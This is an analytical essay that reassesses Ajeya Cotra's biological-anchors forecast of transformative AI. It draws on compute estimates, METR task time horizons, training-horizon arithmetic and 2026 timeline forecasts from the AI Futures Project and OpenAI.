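Passing the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP weakens that anchor but doesn't rule it out. Cotra spread each anchor's probability over many orders of magnitude, and half of the lifetime anchor's probability lay above the median.

The simplified version of her model roughly estimates the effect. If 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP wasn't enough to train TAI, every lower requirement is ruled out. The lifetime anchor's weight then falls from 5% to about 2%, and the short-horizon network's from 20% to 16%. The medium-horizon network gains about one percentage point, and "none of these" rises from 10% to 12%. This probably overstates the change, because TAI would take some time to affect economic growth even if a developer had already trained it.

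The absence of TAI slightly favours the higher anchors, but the abilities of current models favour the lower ones. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each word they process, roughly 1/700 of the number the network anchors assume.

Cotra thought the lifetime anchor could be right in some cases, including that of a small model that learned from a few seconds of experience at a time. Current models seem to fit that description, except that they aren't yet transformative. If ten times more effective compute made them transformative, the requirement would be about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, between the lifetime and short-horizon medians. The short-horizon anchor would then have given a good estimate, but partly for the wrong reason, because it assumed a model as large as a brain.

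Putting modern models on a single scale of effective compute is also problematic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes a model's loss after the first stage of training, which measures how well it predicts text, from what it can do after reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reproduces some of Kaplan's figures. Lower loss and higher scores on the capability index are better.

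| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text, but o3 is the most capable. An estimate of algorithmic progress based on text prediction would leave out nearly all of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3. The threefold rate may therefore be too low for comparing today's models with Cotra's anchors. However, nobody knows whether gains from reinforcement learning would extend to everything TAI has to do.

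### Why METR's time horizons don't rule out short training horizons

Scott Alexander went further in his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. He ruled out the "seconds" anchor because AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds and was moving through the range of hours. He also doubted that TAI would need a horizon of years, because most human projects take less time or can be split up. The AI Futures Project had guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously accelerate its own development. If so, Alexander thought, all three of Cotra's bands were wrong by at least a factor of ten.

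His argument treats two different quantities as one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon by how long a task takes a human expert. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, then finds the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The result measures the difficulty of the tasks a finished model can do. It isn't even the time the model spends working, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

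Cotra's effective horizon length instead describes how a model learns. It is about a second or less for a model that learns by predicting the next word. The same model might later finish a programming job that takes a person all day, because the text it learned from contains long arguments, whole programs and records of people finding their mistakes. Its task time horizon would then be a day, although its effective horizon length would still be about a second.

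A long task time horizon could therefore be evidence for the short-horizon anchor. If developers got models to do day-long tasks mainly by training them on individual words, those tasks didn't require long training horizons. If they succeeded only after training models on vast numbers of day-long tasks, that would favour the medium-horizon anchor. METR's measurements can't show which happened without information about training.

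Part of Alexander's argument still holds. A model that can do only tasks lasting a few seconds wouldn't transform the economy, so TAI will need a long *task* horizon. And if training with far more compute than the short-horizon anchor requires didn't produce TAI, that would be evidence against the anchor, but assuming a threefold yearly gain, nobody has trained a model with that much compute yet.

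### How far task time horizons have risen

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress then sped up.

| Model | Task time horizon |
|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
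| GPT-6 Astra (November 2026) | about a working week |

The last figure comes from press coverage of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its old tasks, and the update added much longer ones.

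The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. The 95% range for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

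Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor also doesn't always raise its difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The same problem would affect any use of task horizons as a stand-in for Cotra's bands, which treat every factor of ten alike.

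METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real research is much messier. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he compares the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time with an extrapolation of METR's trend. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his central estimate for Google (about 9 minutes).

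OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that same month, said the company had built an "automated research intern" able to carry out tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI specified *well-defined* tasks under human direction, and it didn't promise 80% success. Both descriptions could be accurate. If Naam is right about ordinary research work, though, current training methods have achieved less than METR's headline figures suggest, and those figures are weaker evidence for short horizons.

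### How much current training uses long horizons

Long horizons would come from reinforcement learning. Suppose a model reads and writes 100,000 words while working on a program and gets one reward at the end. At Cotra's rate of three or four words a second, the horizon is about eight subjective hours, close to the middle of her medium band.

Anthropic's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP combines text prediction with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't tell us how large a share such episodes have. But even a large share would leave the average horizon short. Nesov's guesses imply that an Opus 4 model learned from about 27 trillion tokens, the words and parts of words that language models process, or roughly 20 trillion words. Suppose reinforcement learning added another 20 trillion words, all in episodes of 100,000 words. That would be 200 million episodes, and the average experience per data point would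 be:

(20 trillion + 20 trillion words) / (20 trillion + 200 million data points) ≈ 2 words

Two words take just over half a subjective second. Eight-hour episodes would make up half of the model's experience but only one in 100,000 of its data points. Cotra had worried that 1% of data points might have to be long, which would raise the average length to about five minutes in this example.

By Cotra's averaging method, current training is therefore almost certainly short-horizon, and it has produced models that finish long software tasks. This fits the view that text prediction teaches a model most of what it needs, so it can learn longer tasks from relatively few examples. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 also fits this view if, as seems likely, o3's reinforcement learning used far fewer data points than its text prediction.

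More reinforcement learning didn't immediately bring much longer task horizons. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought that scaling it up might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He found that progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later, so his expectation was early but not badly wrong. Someone who believes in long horizons could say that developers had simply begun using the extra compute that longer episodes require, and the public figures on training aren't detailed enough to refute this.

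The best evidence for longer horizons comes from the tasks models still do badly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

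This is roughly what Cotra's long-horizon hypothesis predicts, since the missing skills produce results slowly. But scoring a philosophical argument doesn't take long. Training is difficult there because nobody has an agreed answer to train against, so more subjective time per data point wouldn't necessarily help. The philosophy result could count as a long-horizon failure under Cotra's broad definition of horizon length, which also covers unreliable feedback, but not under her narrower definition, which is about sequences of steps.

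The evidence favours short horizons for software and other work that a computer can check, but leaves the question open for research judgment. The 2020 forecast depended on research judgment because Cotra expected TAI either to take over a wide range of jobs or to do science with little help. Her 2022 revision made short horizons more plausible by supposing that automating AI research might be enough for TAI. But AI research also involves choosing research directions, so the weak results on judgment matter there too.

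### Forecasts made in 2026

The AI Futures Project thinks these remaining gaps will close quickly. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast among them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

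Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November 2026. When they kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the new estimate, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

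A great deal depends on one uncertain measurement. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3-fold to threefold. If it were 1.3-fold, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Lifland and his colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they hadn't worked out why their earlier model was so far off.

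OpenAI has a similar goal with a slightly later date, March 2028. In September, it reported strong progress towards an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | AI researchers preferable to the best human team | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
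| OpenAI (September 2026) | Automated AI researcher working under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| Cotra (2022) | TAI | Median about 2040 |

The dates differ partly because they refer to different milestones. AI could replace researchers at an AI company while still doing badly in law or teaching, and it could do well in all of these before economic growth became ten times faster. Lifland and his colleagues also assumed there would be no substantial deliberate slowdown.

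But AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would probably soon become transformative by Cotra's definition, and Lifland's group gave such AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. The group therefore expects much faster progress than Cotra did in 2022, when she had four years less evidence.

Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that dates beyond the 2040s had become the view of people who expect current methods to fail. Cotra reached 2050 by assuming the opposite, that existing methods would probably work once developers could afford enough compute. Someone who predicts 2050 today therefore probably has different reasons from hers.

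Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best 50% time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below roughly 40 hours. By March, when Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, she thought this prediction was much too conservative. The time horizon reported in November was a working week, or about 40 hours, at the edge of what she had considered likely in January, although METR had changed its tasks by then. These predictions concern software, so they don't translate directly into a new date for TAI.

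Cotra originally defined TAI as AI that would make the world economy grow by about 30% a year. Nothing like that has happened, so her 2050 median is not yet falsified. She gave TAI about an 8% chance of being affordable by 2030, so its arrival in 2028 would be strong evidence against her forecast but would not strictly contradict it.

The next few years should be more informative about the anchors than the last six. If Nesov is right about the size of Anthropic's next training run, and algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, matching that run with 2020 algorithms would take about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is within a factor of about three of the short-horizon median. If TAI arrived soon afterwards, that would favour the lower anchors. At recent growth rates, training runs would reach the medium-horizon median in the early 2030s. If economic growth were still ordinary several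 years after that, the higher anchors and "none of these" would deserve much more weight than Cotra gave them.
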